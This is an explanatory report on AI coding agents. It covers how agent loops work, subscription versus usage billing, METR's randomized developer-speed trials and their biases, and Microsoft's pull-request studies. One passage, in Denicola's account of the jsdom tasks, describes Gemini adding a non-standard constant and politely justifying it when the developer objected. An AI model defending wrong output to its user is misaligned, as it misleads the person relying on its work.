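# AI coding assistants on large programming tasks: expected gains, actual gains and usage limits

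## What is a coding assistant, and what does its user pay for?

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write, edit or explain code for a developer. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in May–July 2026, 90% of more than 15,000 surveyed professional developers worldwide used a coding agent, the most autonomous kind of assistant, at work at least once a week, and 68% used one every day. JetBrains sells programming tools, including its own assistant, and it reweighted the answers to correct for familiarity with its products. People who answer long surveys about developer tools probably like such tools more than average, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

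Developers and their employers adopted these assistants mainly to work faster. It is hard to establish how much faster they now work, because the assistants became a different kind of tool within about three years and "faster" can mean at least three different things.

### From autocomplete to agents

The early assistants were a form of autocomplete. As the developer typed, the model proposed the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the developer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. GitHub Copilot worked this way when it brought AI-assisted coding to wide notice in 2023. Chat came next. The developer asked a question in plain words, got back an explanation or a block of code, and pasted the code in by hand. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, still offers a version of this called Ask, which can read a project but cannot change its files, according to Cursor's *Agent mode*.

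A coding agent works through many steps by itself. It reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Its language model may be the same one that answers in a chat window, but the agent also has tools, which are small programs for searching a project, changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a model without tools can only respond with text. The shift to agents was quick. OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Codex AI Agent for Developers* (2025) described it as a tool for generating code, fixing issues and writing tests with little input from the user. A year later, GitHub (2026) wrote that Copilot had grown from an in-editor assistant into a platform for long sessions that work across a whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history.

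Four products lead the market in late 2026, and their ranking has changed within months. The shares below come from the JetBrains survey. Many developers use more than one product.

| Product | Maker | Used at work, May–July 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 39% | 18% (January 2026) |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, part of Microsoft | 21% | 29% (a year earlier) |
| Codex | OpenAI | 16% | 3% (January 2026) |
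| Cursor | Cursor, part of SpaceX | 12% | 18% (January 2026) |

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is itself recent: Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, put the price at $60 billion.

These products change so quickly that a name is a poor guide to what a study tested. The Copilot in a 2023 trial completed lines of code, but the 2026 version may work unattended for hours. Research has also lagged behind the market. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of assistant users from 2023 to 2025 and found that ChatGPT and Copilot dominated them, with a notable lack of work on agents. A figure for "AI coding assistants" therefore means little without its date and the kind of tool tested.

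### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix discount codes that no longer reduce the total at checkout. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces what happens next inside Codex, and the other agents work in much the same way.

A program on the developer's computer, called the harness, first assembles the prompt, which is the text sent to the model. The prompt starts with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any rules the team has written for its project, and a note of the folder the agent is working in. The developer's request comes last and is usually the smallest part.

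Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Vendors price their models by the token, with different rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). Many current models produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills that reasoning as output.

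The model replies with either a closing message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something. In the shop's case, it replies with a tool call to search the project for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then requests the contents of two files. In the reply after that, it edits one of them, and then it calls for the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended.

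One test might fail because the edited code now applies the discount twice for members. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model produces a second edit, and the tests pass. The model writes a closing message and the loop stops. Anthropic gives a nearly identical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests" and sums up the pattern as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Autocomplete has no equivalent of the retry, so the developer had to notice the mistake.

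The agent's check only catches errors that the tests cover, though, so the developer still has to review the edits. If nobody had written a test for members' discounts, the first edit would have passed and the shop would have lost money. The worked example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a "like" button, also ends with a manual check by the person who asked for the button.

Everything the model receives at one step is its context, and the context window is the limit on the combined size of the context and the model's reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the company's current models have a window of one million tokens in Claude Code, or about 750,000 English words by OpenAI's rule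 of thumb.

That is plenty for the discount bug. On a long job, however, the prompt grows with every file and test result, and the harness resends all of it at each step, so token use climbs much faster than the amount of code produced. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single message. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An instruction the developer gave in the morning, such as "leave the payment code alone", could be missing by the afternoon. Anthropic also states that accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, an effect engineers call context rot, so problems can start well before the window is full.

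Fixing the discount bug involved two files and took a few minutes. A large task is a programming job that spans many files or many hours of work, such as a major new feature, a new system, or a migration. A migration moves existing software to a different language, library or database. Vendors offer agents for such work. OpenAI's *Codex* lists migrations among the product's uses, and Cursor has a Project mode, in which one agent plans a feature or migration and assigns parts of it to other agents.

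### How a change reaches users

When the loop stops, the shop's customers still cannot use their discount codes, because the corrected code is only in the developer's own copy of the project. Several people have to handle it before it helps anyone.

The developer first checks the edits and discards any that are wrong. The developer then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the team's shared codebase that shows line by line what would be added and removed. One or more colleagues review it and may ask for corrections, in which case the developer or the agent edits the code again. Once the reviewers approve, someone merges the change into the shared code. Finally, the team releases the new version to users, which may happen within the hour or weeks later.

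AI tools now review code too. GitHub sells code review by Copilot, and Cursor's Bugbot looks for bugs and security holes in pull requests. In most companies, however, a person is still responsible for the merge.

Researchers like to count pull requests because each one leaves a dated public or company record with a name attached. A developer's throughput is the number they finish in a given period. This is a rough measure, since a pull request may do anything from correcting a spelling mistake to replacing a payment system, and a developer who splits the same work into smaller pieces will appear to have done more.

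Records of this kind also partly show how much code now comes from agents. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub as of 1 December 2026 and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. The true share is very likely higher, because users can switch off the attribution line that tools such as Claude Code add to their changes, and code from autocomplete tools carries no mark. The sample also leaves out private repositories, where companies keep most of their work.

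### Two ways of paying

A developer can pay for the same agent by subscription or by usage, and OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed both options in May 2026. The ChatGPT Plus plan cost $20 a month and had a usage limit, a cap on how much a person may use the assistant in a given period. The period was five hours, and further weekly limits could apply. A subscriber who reached the cap could wait, switch to a smaller model or buy extra credits. A developer could instead connect Codex to a billing account through an API key, a kind of password for programs. The developer then paid no monthly fee, and OpenAI charged for the tokens used, which is called usage-based billing.

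With a fixed monthly plan, a subscriber pays nothing extra for a very long job, and the vendor bears the cost until the usage limit stops the work. With usage-based billing, no such limit stops the work, and the customer's bill grows for as long as the agent runs.

Agents made fixed-price plans harder to sustain. Copilot's paid plans used to meter most work by the request, so a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had been covering much of the difference and concluded that it could not continue. Since 1 June 2026 Copilot has combined a fixed fee with metering by use. The Pro plan still costs $10 a month, but the fee now buys $10 of credits, and each session uses them up according to the tokens it consumes. Subscribers can buy more when the credits run out. Autocomplete is still not metered, which suggests that it is much cheaper to run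 than an agent.

Employers also limit use. A company on a Copilot business plan can set a budget for each employee, so a developer may reach a limit even when the vendor would sell more usage.

### Three meanings of "gain"

The most direct gain is time saved on a task. The usual measure is speedup, the time a task takes without the assistant divided by the time it takes with it. A job cut from four hours to two has a speedup of 2, and a speedup of 1 means no change. Percentages cause confusion because taking 25% less time is a speedup of 1.33, while getting 25% more done in the same time is a speedup of 1.25.

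Time saved on a task is different from higher output per developer, which is commonly measured by throughput. An hour saved raises output only if the developer spends it on further work that gets finished. Value to the organisation is even less directly tied to time saved. It means that the company earns more, spends less, has fewer breakdowns or gets a product to customers sooner, after paying for the assistant.

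A hypothetical example shows how a team can write code faster without delivering more. Five developers maintain a shop's website. Each spends 20 hours a week writing code and opens two pull requests, which take ten hours apiece. One senior engineer reviews everything and has time for ten pull requests a week, which is exactly what the five produce. The team then adopts an agent that cuts the time to write a change from ten hours to five, a speedup of 2. Each developer now opens four pull requests a week, but the reviewer still gets through only ten of the twenty, so the backlog grows by ten every week. Customers still receive ten changes a week, and the company now also pays for the agent.

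Suppose the company then finds a second reviewer, so twenty changes a week reach customers and output per developer doubles. Whether the company is better off depends on what the ten extra changes are. If the team was already doing the most useful work on its list, the extra changes may be features that few shoppers use, and somebody has to maintain them for years.

Most of the evidence on assistants concerns individual developers. Vukovic and colleagues surveyed staff at one technology company in May 2025. Of the 57 who replied, 44 estimated their own productivity gain at 25% or more, and 26 at 50% or more. Nobody timed their work or compared their answers with the company's results. Most of the 35 earlier surveys in the review had the same narrow focus on immediate productivity or single tasks, and only four covered quality assurance. Any of the five developers at the invented shop could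 have honestly reported a gain of 100% in such a survey, in weeks when customers received nothing extra.

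## How much faster did developers expect to work, and how much faster did they?

Checking a developer's claim to work 25% or 50% faster requires timing similar work with and without the assistant. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test between February and June 2025. It also asked the developers, before and after, how much time they thought AI saved them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

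### The early-2025 trial

The study's sixteen developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and similar jobs that the project needed, and METR asked them to split any task that would take more than two hours. For every task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tool or none on the tasks that allowed AI, and no generative AI on the rest. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

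The developers defined each task before the coin flip and METR measured the hours it took, which protects the result from being inflated by extra output. Earlier studies had counted pull requests or lines of code, and an assistant can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code. The developers reported their own time, including corrections after a colleague's review, and recorded their screens.

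The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Beforehand they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR also offered outside experts money for accurate predictions of the result. The 34 economics experts predicted 39% less time, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38% less.

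The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% more time. This is decent evidence of some slowdown but poor evidence of its size. METR estimated the 19% slowdown with a regression that in effect compares tasks of similar forecast length. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts. Those forecasts were good enough for this correction because their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones and were wrong only about how AI would affect them.

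Measured by lines of code, the same 246 tasks would instead have shown a large gain from AI. The developers added 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, looked at the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed, and estimated that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when it was allowed (Kwa, 2026).

### Turning a change in time into a speedup

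METR reports the change in time, *S*, as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1. The speedup is 1 / (1 + *S*). If tasks take 19% more time, the speedup is 1 / 1.19, or about 0.84, so a developer finishes 84 tasks in the time 100 would take without AI. If tasks take 18% less time, the speedup is 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22.

The percentage of time saved and the speedup factor differ more as the savings grow. Taking 10% less time is a speedup of 1.11, but taking 80% less time is a speedup of 5. METR also uses "speedup" for the change in time itself, so its "speedup of -18%" means that tasks took 18% less time.

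### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, three of which concern the setting. First, the developers knew their code so well that an assistant could add little, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Second, the projects were old and very large, and developers reported that AI did worse on such projects. Third, much of what a contributor needs to know about these projects is not written down, so the assistant didn't have it.

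Unreliable output was another cause. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they did accept. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

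The last of the five is over-optimism. Developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, but those who wrongly expected it to help would keep using it.

METR found evidence against six other explanations. The developers mostly used the leading models at the time, and METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, with ten more unclear. METR warned against attributing the result to any single cause, since sixteen developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

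Inexperience with AI tools probably wasn't the main cause of the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used a chatbot, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though 50 hours is a short time to learn a tool that changes how people work. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains why the developers misjudged their speed.

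One participant, Domenic Denicola, described the experience on domenic.me. Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which imitates a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, Denicola worked through 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Cursor's agent kept missing the project's conventions. For example, it wrote new tests without the usual link to the bug that each one covered, although the neighbouring files were full of examples. Google's Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the official web standard, and gave a polite justification when Denicola objected. One job that Denicola had expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours.

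Denicola warned against reading much into any one job, since the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with AI and without. Repetitive work became a sort of game in which Denicola tried to make the agent finish with as little help as possible. Denicola found this more engaging than typing out similar code by hand, but added, "I don't think it was faster."

METR's results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in code the developer does not know. The tools in the study were also soon out of date. When Denicola started, Claude Code had been in preview for only weeks, and OpenAI's Codex agent did not exist yet.

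### The follow-up, and how it went wrong

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original sixteen, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original trial. The method was much the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but said that they did not trust them.

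| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecast | -24% | | 1.32 |
| Early 2025, developers' estimate afterwards | -20% | | 1.25 |
| Early 2025, economics experts' forecast | -39% | | 1.64 |
| Early 2025, machine-learning experts' forecast | -38% | | 1.61 |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning developers, measured | -18% | -38% to +9% | 1.22 |
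| From August 2025, new developers, measured | -4% | -15% to +9% | 1.04 |

These figures suggest a modest gain, but both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data also fit no change or a slight slowdown. The bigger problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from the data.

By late 2025 many developers had adopted agents, and a growing share told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Some refused to take part in the trial, which randomly assigns about half the tasks to be done without AI. One participant said "my head's going to explode" when doing too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If agents help the developers who refuse more than those who take part, the trial underestimates the average speedup.

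Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. This can make the measured speedup far too low. In a made-up example, a developer has four tasks. Three take five hours each, with or without an agent, and the fourth takes 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. Together they take 35 hours by hand and 17 with the agent, a speedup of about 2.1. The developer leaves the fourth task off the list because a coin flip might require doing it by hand, which would take 18 extra hours. METR then times only the other three tasks and finds a speedup of 1, meaning no gain.

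The numbers in that example are realistic, since one participant admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. There are signs of the same thing in the early-2025 trial. In a post titled *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones that were hard to write up neatly. So the 19% slowdown may be somewhat too pessimistic as well, even for its time.

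The pay cut made both problems worse, because a developer may be willing to do an hour of tedious work by hand for $150 but not for $50. It also makes the trials harder to compare, because the shift from 19% more time to 18% less could come partly from a change in who was willing to work for the pay.

Some developers never finished tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers tend to abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest without AI, the no-AI group keeps its easier tasks and its average time is shorter than it should be. The regression can correct for difficulty that developers foresaw, but not for difficulty that emerged while they were working.

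Finally, developers began to run agents in the background, working on another task until the agent finished. The agent's task might take an hour by the clock but ten minutes of the developer's attention, and participants told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks took. A trial that times each task separately can also miss the gain altogether, because two one-hour tasks that overlap may both be finished in 70 minutes, yet each still took an hour.

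For these reasons, METR wrote in its February 2026 update that the measured gains are likely a lower bound and that developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The direction of the bias, however, depends on METR's assumption that higher expected gains mean higher actual gains. The missing people and tasks are those with the highest *expected* gains, and in the early-2025 trial developers expected AI to speed them up when it slowed them down. If those who refused are merely the most enthusiastic about AI, their absence may not lower the estimate much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. It found that AI cut time by about 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer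 had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Expectations therefore tracked results loosely, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger contrast.

TFD also makes a rough estimate of how the missing data would change the average. If half the tasks and developers are missing and they resemble the biggest gainers in the sample, tasks would take about 20% less time on average, a speedup of 1.25. The estimate is deliberately high, but it does not allow for anyone who gains more than the best performer METR observed, whose estimated saving was 25%. A job that shrinks from 20 hours to two would be far outside that range.

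### What METR has tried since

Studies can avoid these refusals by letting every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training for an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

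When the task is fixed, developers can't hold back the jobs that suit AI best, and none of them has to give up AI. However, the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working by hand. The task was also a single job with a clear numerical score, the running time of a script, which is very different from ordinary work on old code. The pilot does suggest that the model's generation matters a great deal, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of the 2025 figures to newer models.

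METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace of AI research rather than the time developers spend, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What people report about themselves

While its trials were having problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Only 87 were software engineers. The rest were mostly academics and PhD students, researchers, founders and managers.

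METR asked respondents about both speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. For value, it asked in three ways how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked respondents to compare years, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

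Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a developer spends seven hours fixing bugs, which AI doesn't speed up, and one hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 27 hours without AI, so the developer can truthfully report working 27 / 8, or about 3.4, times as fast. But the developer would never have spent 20 hours on a dashboard. If the dashboard is about as useful as two hours of bug fixing, the day produced about nine hours' worth of value in eight hours, or about 1.1 times as much as without AI. If the developer had spent all eight hours fixing bugs, as before AI, there would be no gain at all.

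In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) express this pattern as an inequality, in which the gain in value is at least the gain on the tasks people did before AI and at most the gain on the tasks they do now. They call jobs like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks", and such jobs may be common. In another METR analysis, one employee would not have done about half of their sampled work without AI, measured by how long the work would have taken by hand.

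METR gave several reasons to doubt even the lower figures for value. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people who answer a long survey about AI are unlikely to be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious.

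METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information to judge another two. The last respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value.

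### Why self-estimates go wrong, and who might be right

To estimate a speedup, developers have to compare the time they spent with the time they would have spent without AI, which they can only guess. Denicola's account suggests why they guess too high. Prompting an agent and watching it work can be more pleasant than typing, and some of METR's other developers also said that using AI took less effort. Developers could easily assume that work that took less effort also took less time.

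People also overestimate the gain because they think of the jobs they gave to the assistant and forget the rest of the day. In February 2026, METR gave the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and then spends four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

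An analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026 used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. It estimated time savings of between 1.5 and 13 times, which METR regards as a soft upper limit. When several of the staff estimated their own savings, every answer fell below the model's central estimate. So self-reports are not always higher than other estimates, at least among people familiar with the research on self-reports.

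AI companies use self-reported estimates too. Kwa cites a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff in which the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI, and says such figures should be adjusted downward. METR gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

The enthusiasts' best reply is that METR has been timing the wrong people. Developers who run several agents at once, and would not give them up for $50 an hour, are the most likely to report large gains and the least likely to enter a trial. The transcripts fit this argument, since the employee with the highest estimated time saving kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. A trial that assigns tasks one at a time would have missed much of whatever that person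 gained.

But METR points out that the extra work parallel agents produce may be the least valuable, and the most extreme claims held up poorly in the cases METR could check. Taking this evidence together, I think some enthusiasts have gained much more than the trials can detect, but most have gained less than they report.

It is unknown how far developers' actual gains fall short of their estimates. METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and measured times from the same people, its own trial of early 2025, where the estimated and measured gains were about 40 percentage points apart. Those developers mostly used a single assistant on tasks of an hour or two, so the same gap can't be assumed for developers who leave several agents running unattended.

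## What do studies of professional teams find?

METR timed developers working on open-source projects who chose their own tasks. Employers can study far more people because their systems record every pull request. Several have compared staff who used an assistant with staff who did not, and most of these studies found gains, while a few found no change. The best-known figure, however, comes from freelancers working alone on a small exercise.

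### The early trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork in May and June 2022. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft. Every participant had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and the researchers randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, which at the time only completed code. They timed each participant until the program passed twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

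Among the 70 people who completed the exercise, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. That is a speedup of about 2.3 times, though it is often reported as "56% faster". The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% less time, so the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 9 times.

Because access to Copilot was assigned at random, a difference this large is good evidence that Copilot caused it. But the experiment tested only one short exercise, with almost no existing code to understand and no colleague to review the result. GitHub's own economic analysis, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), still used the 55.8% figure to argue that Copilot's benefits were large and growing. Borg and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Echoes of AI* that the experiment had featured in marketing but had never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

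Peng and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the gain. The average guess was 35%, which was too low, whereas METR's developers guessed too high. Participants who had just used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave the same average guess, so the guesses probably reflected expectation more than experience.

Google tested a task closer to its engineers' ordinary work. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service to ten existing files in June and July 2024. A random half used three AI features in Google's own code editor, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and edited code on request. They took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the rest. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the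 time by 21%, a speedup of 1.27. The interval ran from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted effect narrowly missed statistical significance, although the unadjusted difference was significant. The researchers acknowledged a risk of bias because they were evaluating their own team's tools.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three field experiments run over months of normal work, which laboratory tasks can't capture. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer randomly chose which developers got Copilot first, then counted the pull requests that everyone completed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

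Only 8.5% of the developers Microsoft invited signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails to raise the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the invited and uninvited groups to estimate the gain among users. For example, suppose 40% of the invited developers use Copilot, nobody else does, and the invited group as a whole completes 10% more tasks. If the invitation made no difference to people who ignored it, the gain among users must be 10 / 0.4, or 25%. This method keeps the benefit of random assignment but also magnifies the noise, which was already large. Before the trial, the average Microsoft developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week, and in most weeks a developer completed none.

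The results also differed widely between companies. The table gives preliminary estimates for each company from *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024).

| Company | Trial period | Developers analysed | Extra pull requests among users | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022–April 2023 | 1,653 | 31.9% | 14.4 |
| Accenture | July–December 2023 | 311 | 8.7% | 4.4 |
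| Electronics manufacturer | September–October 2023 | 3,054 | 51.4% | 40.6 |

The preliminary combined figure of 30.7% was the plain average of these three, so the manufacturer's very uncertain result counted as much as Accenture's fairly precise one. Weighting each company's result by its precision would give about 11%, nearly all of it from Accenture. Neither average is obviously right if Copilot helped some companies more than others. DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, reports in *Copilot's impact on productivity* that only Microsoft's increase in pull requests was statistically significant on its own in the later version of the paper, which has the 26% figure.

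GitHub's figure of 55.8% less time means 126% more work per hour. The gain in the field experiments was much smaller, at 26% more completed tasks per week. Some of this gap was expected because developers spend only part of the week writing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, understates the drop by describing the field results as roughly half of GitHub's 55%.

### Microsoft's 2026 rollout of command-line agents

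All of these trials tested tools that suggested code or edited it on request. Evidence on agents in a large workforce came from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two command-line agents in early 2026: Anthropic's Claude Code, which Microsoft bought for certain divisions and individuals, and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A command-line agent runs in a terminal, a window where the developer types instructions as text, rather than in a code editor.

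Engineers at Microsoft chose whether to use the agents, and the keenest or busiest probably adopted them first. To account for this, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, built a synthetic comparison group to estimate what the adopters would have done without the agents. The adopters were engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January 2026 and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that. For the comparison, the researchers sampled engineers who never used either agent, divided them randomly into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.

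A statistical model was fitted to data from the previous 461 days to estimate how the adopters' output rose and fell with that of the ten groups. From 5 January, the model used the groups' actual output to predict the adopters' output. If the groups merged less in a holiday week, for example, the model predicted a dip for the adopters, so the holiday did not make the agents look less effective. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

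Both groups of Microsoft engineers could already use Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the 24.0% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to those tools. The gain over working without AI could be larger.

The result supports a causal claim only if nothing else changed for the adopters in January. If many of them worked on a product that shipped that spring, the estimate would wrongly include the extra pull requests from that work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the method by treating 6 October 2025 as the rollout date. They found a change of -1.1%, with an interval from -10.6% to +8.6%, which is consistent with the zero effect expected if the method works. This makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than the comparison engineers', but it can't rule out the influence of something that began in January. The comparison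 engineers are also slightly unusual, since they went nearly four months without trying tools that their employer was encouraging. If some of them were moving into work that involves less coding, the estimate is too high.

Gains from a new tool may also fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, who found that open-source projects adopting Cursor had lost their extra output by the third month. At Microsoft the gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals overlap heavily, so the researchers concluded that the gain had lasted. The gain had clearly not vanished, but a fall of a third would fit the data equally well, and four months is too short to show a slow decline. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the gain at another company grew, from 1.51 times the earlier output after three months to 1.99 times after nine.

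### More days of use, more pull requests

The Microsoft researchers also compared each engineer with themselves, which removes any lasting difference between adopters and everyone else. For engineer *i* in week *w*, they fitted the model

log E[PRs] = *α*ᵢ + *τ*_w + *β*_k

Here *α*ᵢ is the engineer's usual output, *τ*_w is whatever affected the whole company that week, and *β*_k is the effect of using an agent on *k* days, with zero days as the baseline. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. An engineer who merges two pull requests in a week without an agent would merge 2.3 with three days of use and 3.0 with five or more.

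Much of that increase may have nothing to do with the agent. An engineer who takes two days off can't use an agent on all five working days that week and will probably merge less too. Some tasks that suit an agent also happen to produce many quick pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues made a similar point about easier work and described the pattern as an association, not an effect.

An earlier Microsoft study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks. The researchers tried to control for effort by comparing weeks with similar amounts of coding and browser time. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it. They probably weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces, because the increase was greatest for pull requests that touched seven or more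 files, according to DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*. The 40.5% is a causal effect only if heavy Copilot weeks don't differ from the others in some further way that raises output. The researchers state this assumption, but nobody can fully test it.

### The two agents, and the study's limits

Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in the weeks when they used it, and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more. The intervals are narrow and far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The result surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggested that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better because a Microsoft subsidiary makes it. Microsoft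 had also offered Claude Code mainly to certain divisions, so the difference may partly reflect which teams had which tool rather than how good each agent is.

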